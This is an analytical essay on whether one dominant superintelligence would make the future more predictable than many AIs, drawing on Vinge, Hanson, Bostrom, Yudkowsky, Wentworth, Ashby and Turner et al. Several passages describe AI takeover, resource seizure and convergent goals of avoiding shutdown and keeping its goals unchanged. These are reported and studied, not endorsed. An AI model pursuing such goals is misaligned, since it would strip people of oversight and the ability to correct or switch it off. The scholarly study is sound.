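# Whether a single superintelligence would simplify the world enough to make its outcomes predictable

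## What would it mean for the world after superintelligence to be predictable?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Since the 1980s, people who expect such machines have disagreed about whether anyone can predict, even in outline, the world that would follow. Much depends on how many of them would hold power. Some writers argue that a single AI in command would arrange the world around its own goals, leaving fewer possible outcomes. Others expect many AIs to share power and think the results of their interactions would be far harder to predict. Another view is that competition would force a group of AIs to behave fairly regularly, making them easier to predict than a single AI.

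The question matters to anyone who hopes to influence the outcome, because that requires some idea of what present choices will lead to. But it has mostly come up in passing, in arguments about other things, and people who disagree about it often have different questions in mind.

### Vinge's wall and Hanson's fog

The best-known doubt that the world after superintelligence would be predictable comes from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. In *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*). Vinge (1993) explained his reasoning in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural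 selection can work, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. Machines that ran such trials even faster, and used them to design better machines, would in his view begin a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

To support the claim that nobody could see past that point, he cited the experience of science-fiction writers like himself. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had run into "an opaque wall across the future". That is some evidence, but mainly of how hard it is to write a convincing story, which needs far more detail than a forecast. The phrase his critics took up, "completely unknowable", comes not from the paper but from Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University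 dates to 1995.

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organized in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on a mailing list. Vinge was used to hearing doubts about whether machines could match human minds, but this time most of the criticism was aimed at his claim that the world after superintelligence is unknowable.

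Vinge had suggested that people would understand their successors about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, a handicap humans do not have. A mind that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to learn something about minds more capable than itself. He therefore saw the view ahead fading "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon. On this view, forecasts get gradually worse the further ahead they look, rather than becoming worthless at a certain date, and they may get worse much faster for some things than for others.

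Fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve some of the open discussion. In one of them, Hal Finney accepted the comparison, with insects in place of goldfish. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and this crude model works because some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice and roaches thrive alongside people without understanding what people are doing. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict some simple things about far superior minds. But insects got their model of humans from evolution, over many generations in which those with worse models died, whereas humans would have to forecast something they had never met. The comparison shows that partial prediction across a huge difference in intelligence is possible, but not that anyone can do it in advance.

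During the discussion, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. In his reply to the commentators, he admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over five or ten years a more level-headed view, much like Hanson's, had become increasingly plausible to him. He could now picture a superhuman mind whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's, with an enormously more capable organization underneath it.

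Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found the milder wording hard to object to and disputed the timing instead. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that the world a billion years from now is very difficult to envision, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Vinge still used the strong wording when Jayme Lynn Blaschke interviewed him after his retirement from teaching, calling the world after the change "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it.

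The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, pointed out that the strong claim implies not only that people know little about the world after superintelligence, but that they have no way of finding out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to steer events, because they could not tell what any present action would do. This is an incomplete argument against Vinge, since a belief can be paralysing and still be true. But it does show that hardly anyone holds the belief, and Vinge didn't either. In his 1993 paper he compared humanity to someone who sets off an avalanche, with some freedom to choose the starting conditions, even if the right nudge might not be clear. In 1998 he added that if the transition were slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". Vinge evidently believed that some outcomes are more likely under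 one course of action than under another, which is all that steering requires.

### One AI in charge, or many

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including machine design. Vinge later distinguished "weak superhumanity," a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity," a mind that is better in kind. He remarked that a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not add up to any human insight. The case for unknowability depends almost entirely on the strong kind, because a very fast human mind would still have wants and habits that other humans recognize.

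Bostrom's term "singleton" is the usual name for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (Bostrom 2005, *What is a Singleton?*). Such an agency could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and could control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced would all count, but the case that matters for predictability is one dominant AI. Having one decision-maker at the top does not by itself make everything underneath simple, because, as Bostrom notes, a singleton need not be monolithic. It could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and a superintelligent singleton might deliberately increase that variety if doing so helped it reach its goals.

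The physicist Michael Nielsen used a similar idea in the 1998 exchange. His "Dominant AI" seizes control of every area in which humans regard their own dominance as important. Unlike a singleton, it need not be alone, because the definition compares it only with humans and several such AIs could exist and fight among themselves. Nielsen also doubted that AI would become dominant. He observed that very intelligent people often have no wish to rule, and suggested that superintelligent machines might settle into a niche that humans barely use, much as humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth.

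In a multipolar world, several or many AIs hold power and none can overrule the rest. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) describes two ways this could happen. Treaties or interactions among the AIs might prevent any of them from gaining supremacy, even though it remains technically possible. Or there might be a limit to how far an AI can improve itself, so that none could get far enough ahead to dominate. The result would be a web of interdependent agents that nobody could switch off. Takahashi calls only the first case "multipolar" and the second an "ecosystem", but no AI can overrule the rest in either.

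The question is how much people could foresee if one AI came to dominate, compared with how much they could foresee if many shared power. Which of these worlds is more likely is a separate question. Someone may think a singleton very improbable and still expect its world to be easier to foresee. Bostrom thought in 2005 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not eventually form a singleton, while Nielsen called the dominance of AI highly questionable.

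### What counts as a prediction

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he defined prediction as assigning unequal probabilities to different possible futures. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving Clinton a very high probability, which is a useful prediction. By this standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that no useful predictions were possible about a world with a Dominant AI. People could at least start by excluding what the laws of physics forbid. He was much less confident about predicting social, political and economic institutions.

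The standard is a low one. Someone who thinks one future a hair likelier than another already meets it. To compare a world of one AI with a world of many, one needs to know how uneven the probabilities are, and information theory has a measure for that. The entropy of a set of possible outcomes is

H = −Σ p log2 p

where p is the probability that an observer gives to an outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The result is in bits. If there are 1,024 outcomes and each is equally likely, every p is 1/1,024, its logarithm to base two is −10, and the sum comes to 10 bits: the observer would need the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the field, to learn which outcome will occur. With four equally likely outcomes the entropy is 2 bits. Uneven probabilities bring it down further. If one of the four has a probability of 90 per cent and the other three share the rest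 equally, about 0.63 bits remain.

The claim that one dominant AI would simplify the world means that the outcome has lower entropy if one AI dominates than if many share power. Even if this is true, it may not help a forecaster much today. Suppose a single AI would leave four equally likely outcomes (2 bits of entropy), many AIs would leave 1,024 different ones, also equally likely (10 bits), and the forecaster thinks either world as likely as the other. The forecaster's total uncertainty is then 7 bits, which is 1 bit about which world will come plus the average of 2 and 10.

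Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is, so a forecaster who is certain of a false prediction has an entropy of zero. Low entropy is therefore informative only if there are good grounds for the probabilities used to calculate it. Nobody has seen the world after superintelligence, so the whole argument is about those grounds.

### Four distinctions

People who agree on a measure of predictability can still apply it to different things, such as the path the world takes or the state it ends in. Vinge asked in 1993 what would happen "a month or two" after the first superhuman machines appeared. Bostrom's 1998 reply was largely about the state colonized space would eventually settle into. Both could be right, because a process can have an unpredictable path and a predictable end. A marble dropped into a bowl rattles about unpredictably, then comes to rest at the bottom. Weather is the reverse,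 since we can forecast tomorrow's fairly well but not the weather on the same day next year. The path still matters when the end is predictable, because the same end state might lie ahead whether or not humans survive long enough to see it.

People also shift between predicting fine detail and predicting large features. Coarse-graining means describing a system by its large features and dropping the detail. Suppose the 1,024 outcomes are sorted into four groups of 256. An observer who knows which group the outcome will fall into has removed 2 bits of uncertainty, but still has 8 bits left about the details. Bostrom conceded that even if people knew which value would come to rule the future, they might be unable to compute what physical arrangement would best serve it, or to imagine what living there would feel like. But anything becomes predictable if the groups are broad enough, since a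 single group containing every outcome has an entropy of zero. A comparison between one AI and many therefore has to use the same groups for both, and those groups have to separate outcomes that people care about.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Alexander Chislenko, who also took part in the exchange, insisted that every prediction has an observer who estimates selected quantities for a certain time ahead. Vinge made a similar point when he agreed that a person who became more than human would see the singularity as a horizon that recedes as one approaches. A dominant AI might foresee its own world very well. Takahashi argues that it would have to, because it must predict both the other agents and the environment to keep its position. But humans now don't have that foresight, so the AI could find its world predictable even if nobody had been able to forecast it beforehand.

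The last distinction is between forecasts made with and without knowledge of the AI's goal. Suppose that one AI will dominate, that it could have any of 1,024 equally likely final goals (things that it wants for their own sake), and that each goal leads to a different outcome. An observer who knows only that a single AI will win has 10 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, and learning the AI's goal would remove all of it. The contentious assumption here is that the goal determines the outcome. Bostrom proposed something close to this in 1998 as his "track hypothesis", the idea that the future will reach one of a few end states, depending on which value comes to dominate.

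## How would one dominant AI make the world simpler?

Bostrom's track hypothesis starts from two claims. The first is that people will create or become the first superintelligent minds, so they should be able to influence what those minds value. The second is that minds with very advanced technology can make the world conform to their values. Someone trying to predict the world after superintelligence might therefore start by asking what its creators will care about.

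Bostrom thought the list of plausible values for a superintelligence might be fairly short. He called a value plausible if many of the most influential people are fairly likely to hold it around the time the first superintelligence appears. For each plausible value, he called the state of the world that contains as much of it as possible an attractor, the mathematical term for a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. If the value is pleasure, the attractor is the universe with the most pleasure in it. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere that grows at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Inside the sphere it would arrange matter, gradually or perhaps very quickly, into structures that hold as much of the chosen value as possible. Bostrom wrote that once events are on a track, meaning a course of development that leads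 to one of these end states, they will "inexorably approach and terminate in the goal state".

He allowed that the creators might make a serious mistake and end up with a mind whose values nobody intended. His example was a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. He found nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it is hard to see why anyone would choose to build it. A world of park benches is also an attractor, and it is easy to describe. But the forecast is useful only if the list of possible end states is short, and every goal that could arise by accident makes that list longer.

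### The premises

Bostrom made the suggestion in a brief comment, with a "maybe" in front of it, and he did not lay it out as a formal argument. A version that supports a forecast of one AI's world needs six premises:

1. One agent gains power that no rival can undo.
2. That agent has one final goal.
3. The goal stays fixed.
4. The agent can impose the goal on the world.
5. The state of the world that is best by that goal has a short description.
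6. The observer knows the goal.

If all six are true, the observer can foresee at least the large features of the state in which the world will settle.

Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. He rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and look for a worthier purpose. He thought this tendency was at most a law of human psychology. He also wrote that a superintelligence could impose its goal because of its advanced technology.

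He was more cautious about whether there would be a single winner, and said only that he suspected there might not be several independent, competing agents. Strictly, his hypothesis needs one dominant value, not one dominant agent. A million AIs would follow the same track if they all wanted the same state of the world, rather than, say, each wanting to enrich itself. If they wanted different things, something would have to settle whose value prevails, and an agent that nobody could overrule would do that.

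Bostrom assumed a single goal when he matched each attractor with one value. Influential people hold many values at once, and an AI might inherit a mixture. This doesn't defeat the argument, because a mixture with fixed weights still ranks possible worlds and puts one of them first. But there are far more possible mixtures than simple values. Bostrom didn't need the observer to know the exact goal, only a short list of candidates.

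The claim that one dominant AI would make the world simpler also requires that the resulting world have a short description, a premise Bostrom never mentioned. The premise is trivially true if "the state with the most pleasure in it" counts as a description, but a forecaster needs one in terms of things people could observe, such as whether there are any humans and how they live. If the AI's goal is to make as many park benches as possible, the two kinds of description are nearly the same. But if the goal is that billions of people should live as they choose, an enormous number of very different worlds fulfil it equally well. The AI would then be a singleton of the liberal sort that Bostrom described in 2005, and knowing that it was in charge would help a forecaster little in predicting how anyone will live. How much one dominant AI simplifies the world therefore depends on how many possible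 worlds its goal rules out.

### How much a goal rules out

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to measure how much an agent has achieved. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent would like them, counts those ranked at least as high as the outcome that occurred, and divides by the total number of outcomes. The smaller this fraction, the more the agent has achieved. The base-two logarithm of one over the fraction is the agent's "optimization power" in bits.

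Suppose there are 1,024 possible states of the world, and an AI likes four of them equally and better than all the others. If it brings about one of the four, its optimization power is 8 bits, because only 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the states are at least as good by its preferences. A forecaster who thinks all 1,024 states are equally likely has 10 bits of uncertainty. If she learns what the AI wants and is sure that it will succeed, her uncertainty drops to 2 bits.

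Yudkowsky explained the connection with prediction in terms of message length. Being told what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let you describe future events more briefly, and the savings should exceed the length of the description of the mind. Otherwise, you gain nothing by treating the thing as a mind with goals. He imagined thirty coin flips that produce a random-looking string, and asked how anyone could know that no mind had wanted exactly that string. If one did, it exerted 30 bits of optimization power. But it also takes 30 bits to specify the string it wanted, so an observer might as well wait and write down the flips. The agent in this example gets exactly what it wants, but the premise that its goal has a short description is false.

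The measure also leaves out how much uncertainty remains. Suppose each of the 1,024 states comes in 1,024 variants that make no difference to the AI. Of the resulting 1,048,576 states, 4,096 are tied for best. The fraction is still 1/256 and the optimization power is still 8 bits, but a forecaster who knows the goal now has 12 bits of uncertainty left instead of 2. This may not matter to her if the variants differ only in details that she would ignore too. But an AI could be indifferent to things that people care about a great deal, such as which languages survive, and knowing that it would succeed would not help them predict those things.

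A dominant AI would make the world more orderly in the respects that its goal covers, and the disorder would end up in things outside that goal. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so an agent that removes uncertainty in one place has to add at least as much somewhere else. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch determines whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing it into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch and adds at least one bit elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat that flies off into space and matters to nobody.

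The number of bits also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution, which gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. This baseline is easy to specify for a thermostat but harder for a dominant AI, because without that AI another might have come to dominate the world, or many might have shared power. An AI could look very powerful against one of these baselines and much less so against another.

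Optimization power describes where the world ended up, but not whether it would have ended up there from a different starting state. Forecasters need to know the latter because nobody can say exactly what state the world will be in when an AI takes charge. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, made this central to his definition of an optimizing system, which is a physical system that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed along the way.

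One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If you overwrite the guess while the program is running, it goes through different guesses and perhaps takes more steps, but it prints the same digits at the end. Similarly, if someone removes a few walls overnight, a team of builders with a blueprint will put up new ones in the morning. Billiard balls also come to rest, but if you nudge one while they are still moving, they are likely to stop in quite different places. Flint does not count them as an optimizing system because they have no small set of targets.

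He also compared a ball rolling down into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. Gravity alone will get the ball there unless a barrier stops it. The robot can lift the ball over the barrier and, if it is clever enough, deal with many other obstacles. A superintelligence with a firm goal might similarly overcome wars, accidents and discoveries that would now change the course of history.

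But the robot makes the system more fragile in another way. A tiny change to its memory could disable it, or could reverse a sign in its code so that it carries the ball to the highest point of the valley instead. Where the ball ends up now depends much less on the terrain and much more on the contents of a few memory cells. Similarly, if the track hypothesis is true, a forecaster can ignore most of what happens on the way to the end state, but a small difference in the AI's goal could greatly change the outcome.

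Flint pointed out that every such system has limits. A large enough disturbance will keep it from returning to its course, and an AI's hold on the world would have a limit like this too. A "small" target set is also small only relative to the range of starting points. A tree will grow to full size from a seed or a stump, but its branches can divide in countless ways, so a forecaster can probably predict a full-grown tree but not the position of each branch. An AI that hits a one-in-a-trillion target has exerted about 40 bits of optimization power. If a full description of its world takes 100 bits, about 60 are still undetermined.

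### Goals and short descriptions

John Wentworth (2021) showed in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that, for any agent that maximizes expected utility, pursuing a goal is mathematically the same as shortening a description, given the right way of writing the description. Such an agent gives every possible state x a number u(x), higher for states it prefers, and acts to make the average of that number as high as it can.

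The proof uses a basic fact about codes. If you expect state x with probability P(x), the most economical code uses −log2 P(x) bits for it, so that common states get short descriptions and rare ones get long descriptions. Morse code works on this principle, with a single dot for the letter e and four symbols for q. Wentworth chose a set of probabilities, here called Q, to match what the agent wants instead of what anyone expects:

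log2 Q(x) = αu(x) + β

α is any positive number, and β is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This rescaling is allowed because multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agent's choices. In the code that fits Q, state x takes −αu(x) − β bits. States the agent likes more have shorter descriptions, so maximizing average utility also minimizes average description length.

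If three states have utilities of 2, 1 and 1, and α is 1, then β is −3 and the states' probabilities under Q are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent's favourite state takes 1 bit to describe, and each of the others takes 2. An observer who thinks all three are equally likely expects a description of about 1.67 bits. The expected length falls to 1 bit once the agent is sure to bring about its favourite.

If P stands for the observer's probabilities, given what the agent does, the average length splits into two parts:

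average length = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the outcome. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the observer's probabilities are from Q and is zero when the two are the same. (The post had P and Q reversed in this term, as a reader, Leon Lang, suspected.) An agent can therefore shorten the description by making the outcome more certain or by moving its probabilities closer to Q. A commenter noted that an agent able to set any probabilities would put all the probability on its single best state. The entropy would then be zero, and an observer who knew the goal and could work out the best state would know the outcome. If several states tied for best, the agent would have no reason to narrow the outcome to one of them.

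With the same goal, a more powerful AI removes more uncertainty about the world. In the discussion below the post, Rohin Shah imagined an AI that could never build more than ten paperclips. Its world might take 100 bits to describe beforehand and 1 bit once the AI had finished. If the AI could build 10^100 paperclips, the world would have to be big enough to hold them, and might take 10^101 bits to describe beforehand but still only 1 bit afterwards. An infinite world with no limit on utility causes a technical problem, because the probabilities in Q may no longer add up to one. Wentworth's answer was to use the differences in length between descriptions instead of the length of each one.

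The theorem gives the AI's favourite world a short description in a code that Wentworth built from the AI's own preferences. In that code, a state the AI strongly prefers gets a short description even if it looks like noise to everyone else. The length also depends on α, which is arbitrary. With α set to 2 in the example above, the favourite state takes about 0.58 bits and each of the others about 2.58. A human forecaster uses a different code, based on what humans know and expect, and the theorem does not imply that the AI's world will be any shorter to describe in that code.

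A commenter called tailcalled gave an everyday example. When someone speeds up a badly written program on a server, a wide range of other tasks immediately uses the freed computing power, so the machine as a whole does more different things than before. Wentworth replied that optimization shortens the description only of its target, here the program's running time, and not of the whole system. A dominant AI could therefore achieve its goals exactly while the rest of the world stays as varied as before.

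Another commenter, localdeity, worked out how small the effect can be. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, so picking one out takes 100 bits. An agent hates a quarter of them, chosen at random, and likes all the others equally. If it gets everything it wants, picking out a state still takes 99.58 bits. Wentworth called this a feature of his approach, because an agent that likes so many states is easy to satisfy and the measure reflects that. He is right, but a superintelligence with this goal could have unlimited power and still leave the future almost as uncertain as before, so knowing that one AI is in charge may not be enough to predict the outcome.

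### Simple outcomes and complex controllers

Bringing about a narrow outcome takes more than a narrow goal, because the world keeps changing in ways the AI did not choose. Wentworth suspected that a system can shorten the description only so far with actions that ignore its surroundings. To get further, it has to know what is going on and act accordingly. W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), had worked out how much variety this requires. His law of requisite variety dates from the 1950s. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, related it to a theorem of Claude Shannon's about how much noise a correction channel can remove from a signal. In terms of entropy, the law is

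H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(controller)

The disturbance is whatever happens that the controller did not choose. H(controller) is the entropy of the controller's responses, which is at most the logarithm of the number of different responses it can make.

The inequality assumes that if the controller always made the same response, different disturbances would lead to different outcomes. When this holds, anyone who knows both the response and the outcome can work out what the disturbance was. The response and the outcome together must then contain at least as much information as the disturbance, and the inequality follows. It sets a minimum for the uncertainty about the outcome, and a controller that cannot detect the disturbance, or responds to it badly, will leave more.

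Imagine a dial with 1,024 positions, numbered from 0. Every morning something turns it to a random position, which is 10 bits of disturbance. A controller can see the dial and turn it back, but only in multiples of four steps, so it has 256 possible responses, or 8 bits. If the dial is at 807, the controller turns it back 804 steps and leaves it at 3. It can always bring the dial to 0, 1, 2 or 3, but it can't narrow the outcome any further, so 10 − 8 = 2 bits of uncertainty remain. To bring the dial to 0 every day, the controller would need all 1,024 responses, and its behaviour would have to vary as much as the disturbances do.

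A simple outcome requires a complex controller. Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, state that a controller can control something only to the extent that it has enough internal variety to represent it. Conant and Ashby similarly concluded that the brain can regulate successfully only if it learns by forming models of its environment. An AI that kept the world in one simple state would have to respond differently to every storm, equipment failure and act of human defiance that could push the world out of it. A forecaster might therefore be able to predict what the world will look like in a century but not what the AI will do next week. Yudkowsky noticed the same pattern, writing that it helps to think of something as an optimizer when its steps are hard to predict in detail but its narrow final outcome is not.

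The AI is also part of the world, so a full description of the world has to include its memory and actions. The variety that has disappeared from the dial is now in the controller's record of how far it turned the dial each day. Someone who wants to know what will happen to people and cities can reasonably leave out the AI's inner workings, but this is harder to justify if its machinery ends up using most of the matter in the solar system.

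The assumption behind the law sometimes fails, and a very simple controller can then have an enormous effect. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) took up Wentworth's question of how much an agent could achieve with a single bit of information, and answered that in a suitable world there is no limit. Destruction is the obvious real example. Opening a dam above a town floods the streets whatever the people there were doing, so the same action leads from many starting points to the same outcome. An AI whose goal required it to wipe out variety might therefore need much less skill than one that had to keep something intricate going, and its world would be easier to predict.

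Many natural processes also settle down without any controller. The mathematician John von Neumann is usually credited with saying, "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." This is not a direct quotation. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the wording to the physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions*, where Dyson recalled a talk that von Neumann gave at Princeton around 1950. Von Neumann was expressing a hope for what large computers might do about the weather, not reporting a result.

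The division between stable and unstable processes is still useful for thinking about a dominant AI. In a stable process, small errors die away, so the AI could leave it alone and a forecaster could predict where it will settle. In an unstable process, small errors grow, which makes it hard to predict but also lets the AI steer it with a small push at the right moment. The AI would have to keep pushing, though. If an error doubles every hour, it adds one bit of uncertainty an hour, and the AI has to remove uncertainty at that rate just to hold the process where it is. If the AI stops for ten hours, the range of possible outcomes becomes about a thousand times wider.

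## How much could be foreseen without knowing the AI's goal?

So far the forecaster has often known what the AI wanted. In reality, nobody knows what a future superintelligence will want. A forecaster without that knowledge has two sources of uncertainty about the world, and if different goals lead to different states, they add up:

H(world) = H(goal) + H(world given goal)

H(goal) is her uncertainty about what the AI wants. H(world given goal) is the uncertainty she would still have, on average, after learning it.

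Suppose each goal leaves four equally likely end states, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If the forecaster has narrowed the goal down to eight equally likely candidates, that adds 3 bits, for a total of 5. If she has 256 candidates, the goal adds 8 bits, for a total of 10. This matches the earlier example of a world shared by many AIs, which had 1,024 equally likely outcomes. With 256 candidate goals, then, learning that one AI will be in charge doesn't reduce the forecaster's uncertainty, even if that AI is certain to achieve its goal.

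The formula overstates her uncertainty when goals overlap. If all 256 goals led to the same four end states, she would have only 2 bits of uncertainty, because the AI's particular goal would make no difference. A forecaster who doesn't know the goal can therefore try to narrow the list of possible goals, or look for things the AI would do under any of them.

### How long is the list of goals?

In 1998 Bostrom thought the list of plausible values might be fairly short, but his later work gave a reason to fear that it could be very long. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that, in principle, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A mind could use such skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand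 on the island of Boracay.

He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he didn't think moral truth would limit which goals an intelligent system could have. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an AI could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defended a narrower version of the thesis, beginning with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe.

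The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. A forecaster who accepts it can't infer from an AI's intelligence alone that it will be kind or curious, but the thesis doesn't imply that counting sand is as likely a goal as any other. Treating every conceivable goal as equally likely is an extra assumption, and a questionable one, because developers train AIs for particular tasks. The forecaster's uncertainty about the goal, H(goal), depends on how AIs actually come to have their goals.

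Bostrom described three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do, and repeated them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is to look at its designers. If they can give an AI a goal that it will keep, a forecaster can ask who they are and what they would want. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that the AI will have the one goal its designers intended, and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the other 255 possible goals. H(goal) falls from 8 bits to about 1.3, and her total uncertainty from 10 bits to about 3.3. This large reduction depends on the designers being able to install the goal they intended, and whether they can is one of the most disputed questions about advanced AI.

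Another way is through inheritance. A digital mind copied in detail from a human brain might keep that person's motives even after becoming superintelligent. Bostrom urged caution because the copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. Even a perfect copy would leave much uncertain. A forecaster who knew that the AI began as a human could probably rule out sand-counting, but people want very different things, and few have ever had the power to remake the world.

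His remaining method is to look for what he called convergent instrumental reasons. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps with its final goal, and it is convergent if it would help with a wide range of final goals. This method doesn't rule out any candidate goals, but it may reveal something most of them have in common.

### What most goals have in common

Bostrom's examples of convergent instrumental goals were survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He thought the case for resources was especially strong for a singleton. Once an AI could build spacecraft that copy themselves, it could gradually colonize much of the observable universe with one successful launch. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter for defences, or for computers to plan what to do at home.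 An AI that wanted to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that it had made 32, if it had no better use for them.

He therefore expected an extremely wide range of goals to lead to the growing sphere he had described in 1998. He was less sure about an AI with rivals, because others might already have taken the resources within reach, and strategic considerations complicate the reasoning "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". On this point, his argument supports the view that one AI is easier to predict than many.

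But Bostrom added that we can predict only that a superintelligence would pursue these instrumental goals, not how, because it could find ways of pursuing them that humans would never think of. An IEET post on his thesis concludes that convergent goals make such AIs "slightly more predictable from a human standpoint". If all 256 goals in the example lead to a sphere of machinery, the forecaster can be certain of the machinery but still has 8 bits of uncertainty about what it is for.

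*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this reasoning into theorems. Its model is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states. In each state, an agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, sometimes together with chance. A reward function, which gives every state a number, represents the agent's goal. The agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time.

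"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the reward for already being in that state. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state will earn 1/2 per step on average. If it can also move to a second state and stay there, it will pick whichever has the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the second option gives the agent more power.

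The central proof uses symmetry. In a simple case, the left path at a fork leads to one resting place and the right path leads to two. If a reward function makes the left path best, swapping the reward of the left resting place with that of one on the right makes the right path best. Every reward function that favours the left path therefore has a partner that favours the right, and some that favour the right have no such partner. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour the side with more options. They count the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, and do not estimate how likely anyone is to build an AI with each reward function.

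One of their results concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run. Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives access to many others, so avoiding being switched off is optimal under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, but a player who survives can go on to thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring.

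This is a useful prediction, but it barely narrows down the final outcome. Suppose an agent can settle in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Being switched off has a one-in-ten chance of being best, so a forecaster can be 90 per cent confident that the agent will avoid it. But the agent is equally likely to choose any of the ten states, which leaves her with about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, the maximum for ten states. With a million states, she could be almost certain that the agent would avoid being switched off, but only because there are so many other states it might prefer, and she would have about 20 bits of uncertainty about where it would settle.

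Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but real systems see only part of their surroundings and are rarely optimal. Their symmetry argument treats all reassignments of the rewards alike, but they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their appendix describes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. They also left open when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

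### Does a random goal lead to power-seeking?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's claim in *Instrumental Divergence* by imagining a superintelligence called Sia and assuming that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse, that resources would be useful to Sia if she had them and that it would be rational for her to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take. Similarly, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind would make the milk late.

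In Gallow's model, every possible world satisfies Sia's desires to some degree. An observer expects the same degree of satisfaction from each world and thinks it as likely to exceed that expectation by any given amount as to fall short by the same amount. Learning how well one world satisfies Sia tells the observer nothing about how well another does. The worlds include what Sia does in them, so she may care about her own actions as well as their results. For example, an AI that likes calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to stop to turn humans into raw material.

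Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. When there are more than two, she may be more likely to choose some than others, but none can be ruled out. If there are n acts, the chance that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25 per cent for three acts.

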